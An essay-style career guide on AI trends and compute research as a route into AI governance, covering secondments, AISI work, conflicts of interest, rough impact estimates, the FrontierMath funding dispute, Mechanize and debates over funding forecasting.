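GovAI's *Lennart Heim* lists his early responses to the White House science office, a US commerce agency and a task force on public computing for AI research, along with a submission to Britain's Future of Compute Review. When the review came out, Heim and his colleagues wrote that it didn't address how to make sure people use compute responsibly. So a good response may change nothing, but it gives the writer a public record on the subject that officials looking for an expert may find.

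Expert pools let researchers work on the rules. Heim and Sevilla contributed to the European Commission's study of compute thresholds, and the OECD's *Lennart Heim* lists him in an expert group on compute and climate. Some outsiders also help with the drafting. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the process that produced the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The code sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act.

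Contract work lets researchers stay in their jobs while learning what officials want to know. Epoch AI has worked repeatedly for Britain's technology department. Another British agency commissioned work on compute trends, for which Epoch wrote a short private report and then published the data. Epoch tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants so that its donors don't subsidise its clients. A researcher who answers officials' questions well may become the person they call next time, though the contract is with the institute.

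Fellowships are hard to get into but seem to lead to jobs. About 60% of GovAI's former fellows have a longer-term post in AI governance a year after finishing. That figure includes jobs at companies and think tanks, so the share in government is lower. Fellows are a highly selected group, and some would have found such work anyway. If 40% of all fellows would have, the fellowship made the difference for 20%.

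GovAI also hosts research scholars for a year and lends some of them to government. In 2025 it sent people to Britain's technology department and to the OECD, where two worked in the strategic foresight unit. Scholars have gone on to the AI Security Institute and Microsoft.

A secondment is probably the safest way to try working in government, because the researcher usually has a job to go back to. Lohn joined the National Security Council this way, under a US law that lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and other organisations, according to CSET's *Andrew Lohn*.

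The EU AI Office takes national experts sent by their own governments, so this route mostly suits people who already work for one. Alex Moltzau went there from Norway, which isn't an EU member, and helped write implementing acts, the detailed rules that put a law into practice. He then returned to set up the Norwegian government's AI unit, where he works on national compute capacity, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Alex Moltzau*.

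Permanent posts have the tightest restrictions. US national security jobs normally require American citizenship and a security clearance. Britain's AI Security Institute is more flexible, and in its job ads it encourages people to apply even if they don't meet the standard civil service nationality rules, because it may be able to hire them anyway. Applicants should still check the vetting requirements for the post before planning a move to London.

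### What carries over and what doesn't

Estimation skills carry over well to policy work. In *Forecasting Like a Pro*, Heim says he first asks whether a trend is linear or exponential, because if it is exponential, it is time to alert policymakers. Suppose a government unit tested 10 models last year and 20 this year. If the number rises by 10 a year, the unit will test 60 models four years from now. If it doubles every year, the unit will test 320, too many for an ordinary hiring plan to cover.

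The threat-modelling team that Villalobos joined applies similar methods to a different subject. In a report summarised in GovAI's annual review, Luca Righetti estimated how much AI might add to the risk of bioterrorism. Righetti considered a scenario in which AI lets an extra 10% of people with science degrees make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1%, which Righetti equates to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year.

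An experienced trends researcher could check this quickly by dividing 12,000 by the 0.85-percentage-point increase, which gives an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The result therefore depends heavily on how deadly the epidemics would be. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reached similar median estimates, though all of them were very uncertain.

Judging technical claims is also useful from the start. So is making clear charts, because officials often have to explain a figure to someone more senior within minutes.

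Researchers find timing harder to get used to. In California's review of its frontier model definition, for example, a rough estimate in May was more useful than an excellent one in July, after comments had closed.

Researchers also have to learn to act on thin evidence. Suppose a precaution costs £10 million and would prevent £50 million of damage if a threat is real. It is worth taking if the threat has more than a 20% chance of being real (10 / 50). An analyst who puts that chance at 30–70% can recommend the precaution now, because the whole range is above 20%, even if they consider the estimate too vague to publish.

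Drafting and negotiation take practice, because a sentence in an agreement has to be technically correct and acceptable to everyone who signs it. Carrying out a policy is a separate skill. In Hyperdimensional's *Know Thyself*, Ball writes that he was sure he could draft the Action Plan but much less sure that he was the best person to run it day to day. This doubt was his main reason for leaving. A researcher who enjoys analysis may discover the same thing, and it is better to do so on a secondment than after giving up a permanent job.

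Researchers can learn some of this while still employed. GovAI runs a remote, part-time, twelve-week policy course. It planned an autumn 2026 round aimed at American congressional and executive-branch staff and think-tank researchers. Sixteen people completed the 2025 course.

### Working at the AI Security Institute

Irving's *Reflections on AISI* is the most detailed first-hand account of a technical post in government. Irving wrote it as chief scientist of the AI Security Institute (AISI), when about to leave after two years. According to the institute, Irving led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind before joining as a research director.

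At first, about 80% of Irving's technical advice was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. The other 20% ranged from the statistics of evaluations to AI timelines, a topic close to trends research. By the end, safety cases were down to 20%, and Irving was advising most of the institute's research teams.

Some of the advice affected official texts almost immediately. In Irving's first few days, officials asked for help making the wording of the Seoul Commitments technically accurate. These were a set of safety promises that AI companies made at a 2024 summit. Irving also describes meetings where machine-learning researchers, civil servants, lawyers and policy specialists worked out together how the government should deal with AI.

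Irving had expected to give up safety research for policy advice, but now says that was a mistaken view, because there was much more room for independent research than it had seemed from inside an AI company. Bureaucracy became less of a problem over time because teams that got results gained more freedom.

Irving wrote this favourable account while recruiting for the institute, including for Irving's own job. Irving writes that much of the influence on policy happens behind the scenes, where readers can't check it. A research director also has better access to ministers than a new analyst would. Still, the Seoul example is specific, and it suggests that technical staff can affect a policy text if they are there when officials write it.

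### Political turnover and slow hiring

A change of government can quickly change which departments handle a policy area. In July 2026 Britain's new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up the technology department that had housed the AI Security Institute. The institute and responsibility for AI strategy moved to the Cabinet Office, alongside a new AI Taskforce, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake and warned that three departments would have to work out who does what.

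The AI Security Institute has also changed leaders often. Adam Beaumont, from the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Henry de Zoete, a former prime ministerial adviser, then took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). But the institute survived a change of prime minister and the end of its parent department. Its technical staff are now closer to the centre of government, and their jobs may be more secure than those of its leaders.

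Leung was the prime minister's adviser for about 13 months. She stepped back at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and took part-time roles, including vice-chair of the institute, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Three weeks later, Downing Street was still looking for an AI adviser. EconoTimes' *Burnham Seeks AI and Economic Advisers for Downing Street* (2026) relays a Guardian report that the job would cover AI's effect on work, especially for new graduates, as well as advanced AI and its use in public services. Someone who knew the evidence on young people's jobs would have an advantage.

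In the United States, political appointees normally leave with the administration that chose them, and their policies may go too. After President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, anyone who specialized in carrying it out had to find a new subject. Estimating compute is a safer skill because it remains useful under any rule that mentions compute.

Government hiring is often slow because of security checks and formal approvals, though there is little public data on how long it takes for AI posts. Irving joined the AI Security Institute in December 2023 and started work in April 2024, but he spent part of that time travelling with family, so the four-month gap doesn't measure how long hiring took. An applicant should plan for a delay and keep their current job until they have both the clearance and the written offer.

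### The right to publish

Trends researchers are used to publishing their results and having others correct them. In government, they may have to give their best analysis to a minister and never mention it again. Ball spoke more openly than most White House staff, but he still missed writing for the public and getting criticism from readers. Researchers can face similar limits on contract work before they join a government, since Epoch AI sometimes can't publish what it does for governments on sensitive topics.

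Ball joined OpenAI on July 6, 2026 to lead a new policy team called Strategic Futures. In Hyperdimensional's *That Untravell'd World*, he writes that he wouldn't have taken the job without the right to publish independently. He doesn't need OpenAI's approval to publish his newsletter, social media posts or forthcoming book, and he may disagree with the company in public. The exceptions include lawsuits, unreleased products and other confidential plans.

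These are unusually good terms, and a researcher with an offer from a company should ask for something similar in writing. But the exceptions could be broad. If Ball learned from confidential data that a model was riskier than the public believed, he might be free to criticise the company's policy but not to reveal his best evidence.

Posts on Ball's team's blog give their authors' own views, as Ball (2026) explains in *Introducing Intelligence Age*. This arrangement is useful, but its first real test will be a post that OpenAI's leaders strongly dislike. Ball reports to Jason Kwon, the executive who answered Tom Cunningham's complaint about the company's economic research.

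### Moving between government and companies

Ball's move also raised the question of conflicts of interest. The Revolving Door Project, which monitors government appointments, profiled him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) soon after he joined OpenAI. Axios said in *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* that the company benefited by gaining someone who knows government.

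An official who hopes to work for a company may go easy on it, even without meaning to. There is no evidence that Ball did this. He went to a think tank first, joined OpenAI almost a year after the Action Plan came out, and says the company approached him. But the public can't know what an official was hoping for while drafting a policy, so suspicion is reasonable even when the official has done nothing wrong.

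Inside knowledge is a more concrete problem for compute specialists. Someone who had helped enforce the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would know how closely the Commission checks a developer's figures, which would be very useful to a company planning a model just below the threshold.

People who move from companies into government bring a different risk. Leung went from OpenAI to an institute that tests OpenAI's models. Her experience probably helped the institute understand how AI companies work, which few civil servants knew in 2023. It could also have made her more sympathetic to her former colleagues, or more suspicious of them.

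Part-time roles can create conflicts too. Rajkumar was working for Anthropic by November 2025, and Epoch AI, which publishes scores for Anthropic's models, still listed him as an adviser in March 2026. Ball's *Biography*, written before he joined OpenAI, says he advised METR, which evaluates OpenAI's models. Heim's independent work for both governments and companies could pose similar problems. Clients and readers need to know about such work before they rely on the advice, though none of it is improper in itself.

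Governments can make officials wait before joining a company they dealt with. A long wait would prevent some abuses, but it would also deter technical specialists, who may need an industry job when their post ends or the government changes. A ban only on working on the company's dealings with their old department would restrict them less. Officials should also have to disclose job talks as soon as the talks begin and stop working on anything that affects the prospective employer.

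## Judging whether the work reduces AI risk

Trends research can only reduce AI risk indirectly. An analyst's figure has to reach a decision-maker and change their decision in a way that makes a disaster less likely. If any of these steps fails, the figure doesn't reduce the risk, even if it is accurate and widely quoted.

### A rough calculation

One way to judge the work is to put a number on each step and multiply the numbers together. The numbers below are invented. They describe one analyst's work in one year, and "catastrophe" means an AI disaster that kills everyone.

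| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures the analyst publishes | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Chance that a figure reaches someone with a relevant decision to make | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Chance that it changes the decision | 1% | 5% | 25% |
| Chance that nobody else would have supplied the figure in time | 10% | 30% | 90% |
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe per changed decision | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |

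The middle values give 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.03 changed decisions a year, which is about one every 33 years. Each year of work would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 3 in 100 million. With 8 billion people alive, that is 240 expected lives saved a year, far more than most jobs save. But the low value in the last row would cut the result to 2.4 lives, and the high value would raise it to 24,000.

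Most of the uncertainty in the estimate therefore comes from the effect of a changed decision on risk. If the errors are independent, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of about 160 in either direction. Even if an analyst knew the other four numbers exactly, it could still be wrong by a factor of 100.

The table also assumes that every changed decision helps. If 60% of them lower the risk and 40% raise it by the same amount, the benefit falls to a fifth, or 48 lives. If only 45% lower the risk, the analyst does harm on average. This could easily happen, because an official who learns that AI is improving quickly may tighten safety rules or may instead fund a national project to catch up.

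The total isn't credible, but the method is still useful for comparing two jobs that could influence the same decision, because the decision's effect on risk is the same for both and cancels out.

### Do the figures change decisions?

There is good evidence that influential people see the figures. Bengio and colleagues relied on them heavily, and Epoch AI lists the US Federal Reserve and the International Energy Agency among those that cited its work in 2025. But a citation is weak evidence that the work changed a decision, since writers often look for a figure after deciding what to say.

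Epoch's impact report for that year prints ten comments from a survey of its users. Markus Anderljung of GovAI and Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress both say Epoch is among the organisations they cite most. None of the ten people works for a government, and none names a law, rule or public budget that would have been different without Epoch. Because Epoch chose the comments, the praise matters less than the lack of such an example, which Epoch had good reason to include if it had one it could publish.

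Abi Olvera, whose remark about "motivated reasoning" appeared earlier, also told Epoch that it is "highly trusted by all camps", at least in federal policy circles in Washington. That would matter a lot if true, but it is one person's impression of what other people think, and Olvera doesn't say which camps. It would be more convincing if opponents in a policy dispute cited the same Epoch figure. There is a little evidence of this kind. AI 2027, a scenario in which AI advances very fast and may escape human control, used Epoch's data, although Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, disagrees with its outlook.

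The best-documented case of a changed decision comes from forecasting. *Comment on forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, by the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute (which runs the LEAP panel that Todd joined), describes a tournament whose participants predicted that most AI benchmarks would soon saturate. Coefficient Giving later invited proposals for better benchmarks. Its public announcement cites the tournament, and the institute was told that the forecasts had played a role.

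For trends research, the nearest equivalent is the European Commission's work on compute thresholds. Its guidelines include the two estimation methods that Erben and colleagues recommended, but the threshold they wanted raised is still 10^25 FLOP. On this evidence, a 25% chance that a figure changes a decision looks far too high, and 1% is easier to defend than 5%. The record may look worse than it is because some influence is confidential, but outsiders can't give much weight to examples they can't check.

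### What would people have known anyway?

Meta published its own compute figure for Llama 3.1 405B, so officials learned almost nothing new from Epoch's estimate. Epoch adds much more when a company discloses nothing, as with GPT-4, or when finding the answer takes months of work with satellite images and permits. The value of its benchmark scores is somewhere in between, because the company Artificial Analysis also tests models independently.

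Sevilla recalls that there was little public analysis of AI trends when Epoch began in 2022. Stanford's AI Index and GovAI's forecast of the number of models both rely on Epoch's database, which suggests that they had no ready substitute. Stanford might have built a similar database if Epoch hadn't existed, though probably later.

If a paper had not been published, the most realistic outcome is often that someone else would have published the same figure later. If that would have taken another six months, publishing earlier matters only for decisions made in those six months. An official who reviews a threshold once every two years has a 25% chance of doing so in that time.

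Outside estimates can also become less useful as governments gain the power to request data from developers. The European Commission can now ask developers for their compute figures, so it needs Epoch's estimates less. Legislators, journalists and governments without that power still depend on outside estimates.

### Investors and AI developers use the same data

Google DeepMind commissioned Epoch's report *AI in 2030*, which examined whether shortages of power, chips or data would stop AI from scaling up. Epoch judged that developers could probably overcome each shortage. That conclusion might lead officials to prepare, but it might also lead investors to build more data centres.

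A grantmaker on Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, gave Epoch a small donation after considering the danger that better data could lead more people to join a race to build AI, or show a company that it is falling behind. The grantmaker thought the harm was small, because most people already believe AI is important and the leading companies know more than Epoch does. Good data can also reduce the pressure to race. In the late 1950s, many Americans wrongly believed the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States, and better information could have reassured them.

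This reply is convincing about AI companies but less so about investors, who don't have the companies' internal information either. Epoch has advised Sequoia and Bridgewater, and such clients probably don't pay for information they already have.

### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI paid Epoch to write 300 advanced maths problems for FrontierMath and owns them. Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without naming OpenAI. In December OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, compared with under 2% for earlier models such as GPT-4, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support only after the o3 announcement.

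In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor objected that mathematicians had written problems without knowing who was paying or who would see them. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funder.

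The contract is only a partial excuse. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch needed permission to name OpenAI publicly but was always free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. The contract explains why contributors didn't hear OpenAI's name, but not why many of them didn't know there was a corporate sponsor.

OpenAI could see the problems and all the solutions except those to 50 problems that Epoch was still finalising when it published this account. Besiroglu said OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the material. Critics replied that a company can benefit without training on it. It can test many trial versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever changes raise the score, which speeds up development and may also inflate the final score. A company without the problems gets feedback only when Epoch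 runs the test.

The 50 problems are a useful but rough check. A model that can really solve 25% of such problems would solve between 7 and 18 of the 50 about 95% of the time. The check would therefore expose a mostly fake score, but probably not one that was five percentage points too high.

Under the disclosure rules Epoch adopted afterwards, contributors should learn about funding and data access before they start work. Epoch also says it considers whether it will have full editorial independence before taking on a project. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) includes a notice about OpenAI's funding and access, so people who get the data there also see the disclosure.

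These rules deal with the secrecy, but a client can still influence which subjects Epoch measures. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI also paid for an audit of FrontierMath's data in 2026. That June, according to systems-analysis.ru, Epoch released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, which means 42% had errors. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose but the ranking of models stayed broadly the same. The audit was a public service, whoever paid for it. It also means that anyone who relied on the old scores had underestimated how good AI was at maths.

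### Mechanize and Sevilla's views

In April 2025 Besiroglu and two Epoch colleagues, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, announced Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Mechanize builds simulated workplaces where AI models practise tasks such as fixing software and are graded on the results. It sells the simulations to leading AI companies, which use the grades to train their models.

*A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) quotes Holly Elmore of the campaign group PauseAI US calling Besiroglu a traitor. Another critic thought the announcement nearly confirmed that Epoch's research had been helping AI companies improve their models. Mechanize's founders expect automation to bring explosive growth and higher living standards, so they see faster progress as a benefit.

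Google proposed a $1.5 billion deal for Mechanize's technology and staff, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026). IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) cites a Business Insider report that Google had completed the deal by September and that Besiroglu had worked at Google DeepMind since August.

The invented calculation should include a row for this kind of side effect, but it doesn't. Writing tasks that a computer can grade is useful for both measuring and training AI, so Epoch's staff learn skills that AI companies want. But estimates of harm also need to account for what would have happened anyway. People with these skills and beliefs might well have gone to an AI company even if Epoch had never hired them.

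Epoch AI replies that it hires people with different views about AI and parts with them when their plans no longer fit its mission. If departing staff want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it may negotiate a fair price. This addresses the complaint that Epoch might give away its research, but not the one that donors worried about AI risk helped train people who are now speeding up AI.

Sevilla's own views added to the criticism. In an online discussion of Mechanize, he wrote that he had become more sceptical of AI risk as he learned more. He has said that on balance he supports faster development, so that people can benefit sooner. He isn't very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he is concerned about concentration of power and about people gradually losing influence. He stressed that these are his personal views and that his staff disagree with each other.

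A director's opinions could affect which questions Epoch studies, but they can't easily affect a calculation that anyone can repeat. Sevilla also argues that people can use the data whatever they think of his beliefs. This is the best argument for neutrality, since opponents of regulation have less reason to dismiss a figure from an institute whose staff disagree about the subject.

Neutral information can still lead to bad decisions. Sevilla expects better information to improve decisions on average, and accepts that he won't agree with all of them. Someone who thinks companies and investors will use the data more than regulators do has reason to doubt that the work will reduce risk.

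### Is forecasting overfunded?

A related dispute is whether forecasting is worth funding. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* (2026), a forecaster who once ranked first on the prediction site Manifold criticises donors in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. The forecaster estimates that these donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting, and argues that they can't point to clearly better decisions as a result. Malaria charities, by contrast, can point to about 200,000 lives saved. The forecaster also warns that people may overestimate how useful forecasting is because it is fun.

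The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive gives the fullest reply, arguing that governments and donors spend billions on AI policy, so it makes sense to spend a small fraction of that on finding out whose predictions to trust. The chief executive also argues that the institute should be compared with Epoch or a think tank, whose benefits are also spread out and hard to measure. The chief executive's job depends on the answer, but the reply is candid, and the chief executive is still unsure whether the research will have enough impact.

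Another reader objected that if forecasting is mainly useful for AI, it has to compete with everything else donors could fund in AI safety, which is a higher standard. The objection is fair and also applies to trends research.

The economist Eva Vivalt suggested judging forecasts by how much of an organisation's spending they inform and how far they change it. Vivalt could think of interested organisations that together spend over $100 billion a year, but expected most to do nothing substantial with forecasts. If forecasts inform 0.1% of that money and make that share 5% more effective, the gain is $5 million a year, which would take 20 years to repay $100 million. If they inform 1%, it would take two years.

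The criticism is aimed mostly at collecting quick predictions from many people. In a discussion of *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, one forecaster agreed that this has a poor record so far but defended detailed analysis that gives people new ways to think about a problem. The criticism also applies less to trends research, because an estimate of how many chips a company has today is useful even if nobody can predict next year's number, though a long extrapolation to 2030 lacks that advantage.

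Small projects don't need to achieve much to be worthwhile. The organiser of a yearly AI forecasting survey spent 18 hours setting up the 2026 round, and guessed that helpers spent another 20 to 60. The organiser still considered running it a borderline decision.

### Comparing trends research with other safety careers

The table compares trends research with three other ways to work on AI risk. Its last column gives only rough signs of how crowded each field is.

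| Work | What a good recruit might add | Who it suits | Signs of crowding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends research | An important figure sooner, or with fewer errors | Careful estimators who write clearly | Few employers, but Epoch plans to more than double its staff |
| Technical safety research | A method that makes models safer, if developers adopt it | Strong machine-learning researchers | MATS made offers to 5.7% of applicants, across all its tracks |
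| Evaluation | Evidence of a dangerous ability before release | Engineers who like finding faults | METR's high pay suggests that suitable people are scarce |
| Direct policy work | A better rule, or a bad one stopped | People who can draft and negotiate | Fellowships accept about one application in 200 |

Technical research and evaluation can reduce risk in fewer steps, because a developer may fix a fault as soon as someone finds it. But a safety method might also make a company confident enough to release a model it would otherwise have held back. Direct policy work doesn't depend on an official noticing a figure, but a change of government can undo it.

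Suppose an official changes 0.3 relevant decisions a year, ten times as many as the analyst in the invented calculation. If an applicant is a tenth as likely to get the official's job, applying for either job has the same expected influence. But applications take hours and the job may last years, so it makes sense to try for the official's job first.

Crowding matters less if the applicant is unusually good at the work. Taking a post adds only 5% of its value if the runner-up would have done 95% as well, but all of its value if the employer would otherwise have left it empty. After its large grant in October, Epoch may find good researchers harder to get than money, which would make a strong recruit more valuable. As Epoch grows, though, it will probably move on to less important questions.

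In *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, a 2022 discussion, one participant concluded that the details of each case probably outweigh such general arguments. An applicant can find out a lot about a particular post by asking:

- Which decisions could these figures change in the next two years, and who will make them? An employer that can only name an audience, such as "policymakers", may not have thought about this.
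- Has an earlier figure changed a decision? Two drafts of a rule, from before and after a briefing, are much better evidence than a citation.
- Who else would publish the figure, and how much later?
- Who sees the results first? If investors or AI companies get them months before the public, they also get most of the benefit.
- Who pays, who owns the data, and can either of them delay publication or keep the funding secret?
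- Where did the last five people to leave go?
- If the applicant turned the job down, would the employer hire someone almost as good?
- What would the applicant do instead? A post with modest effects may still be the best choice for someone whose alternative is to spend another year applying for fellowships.
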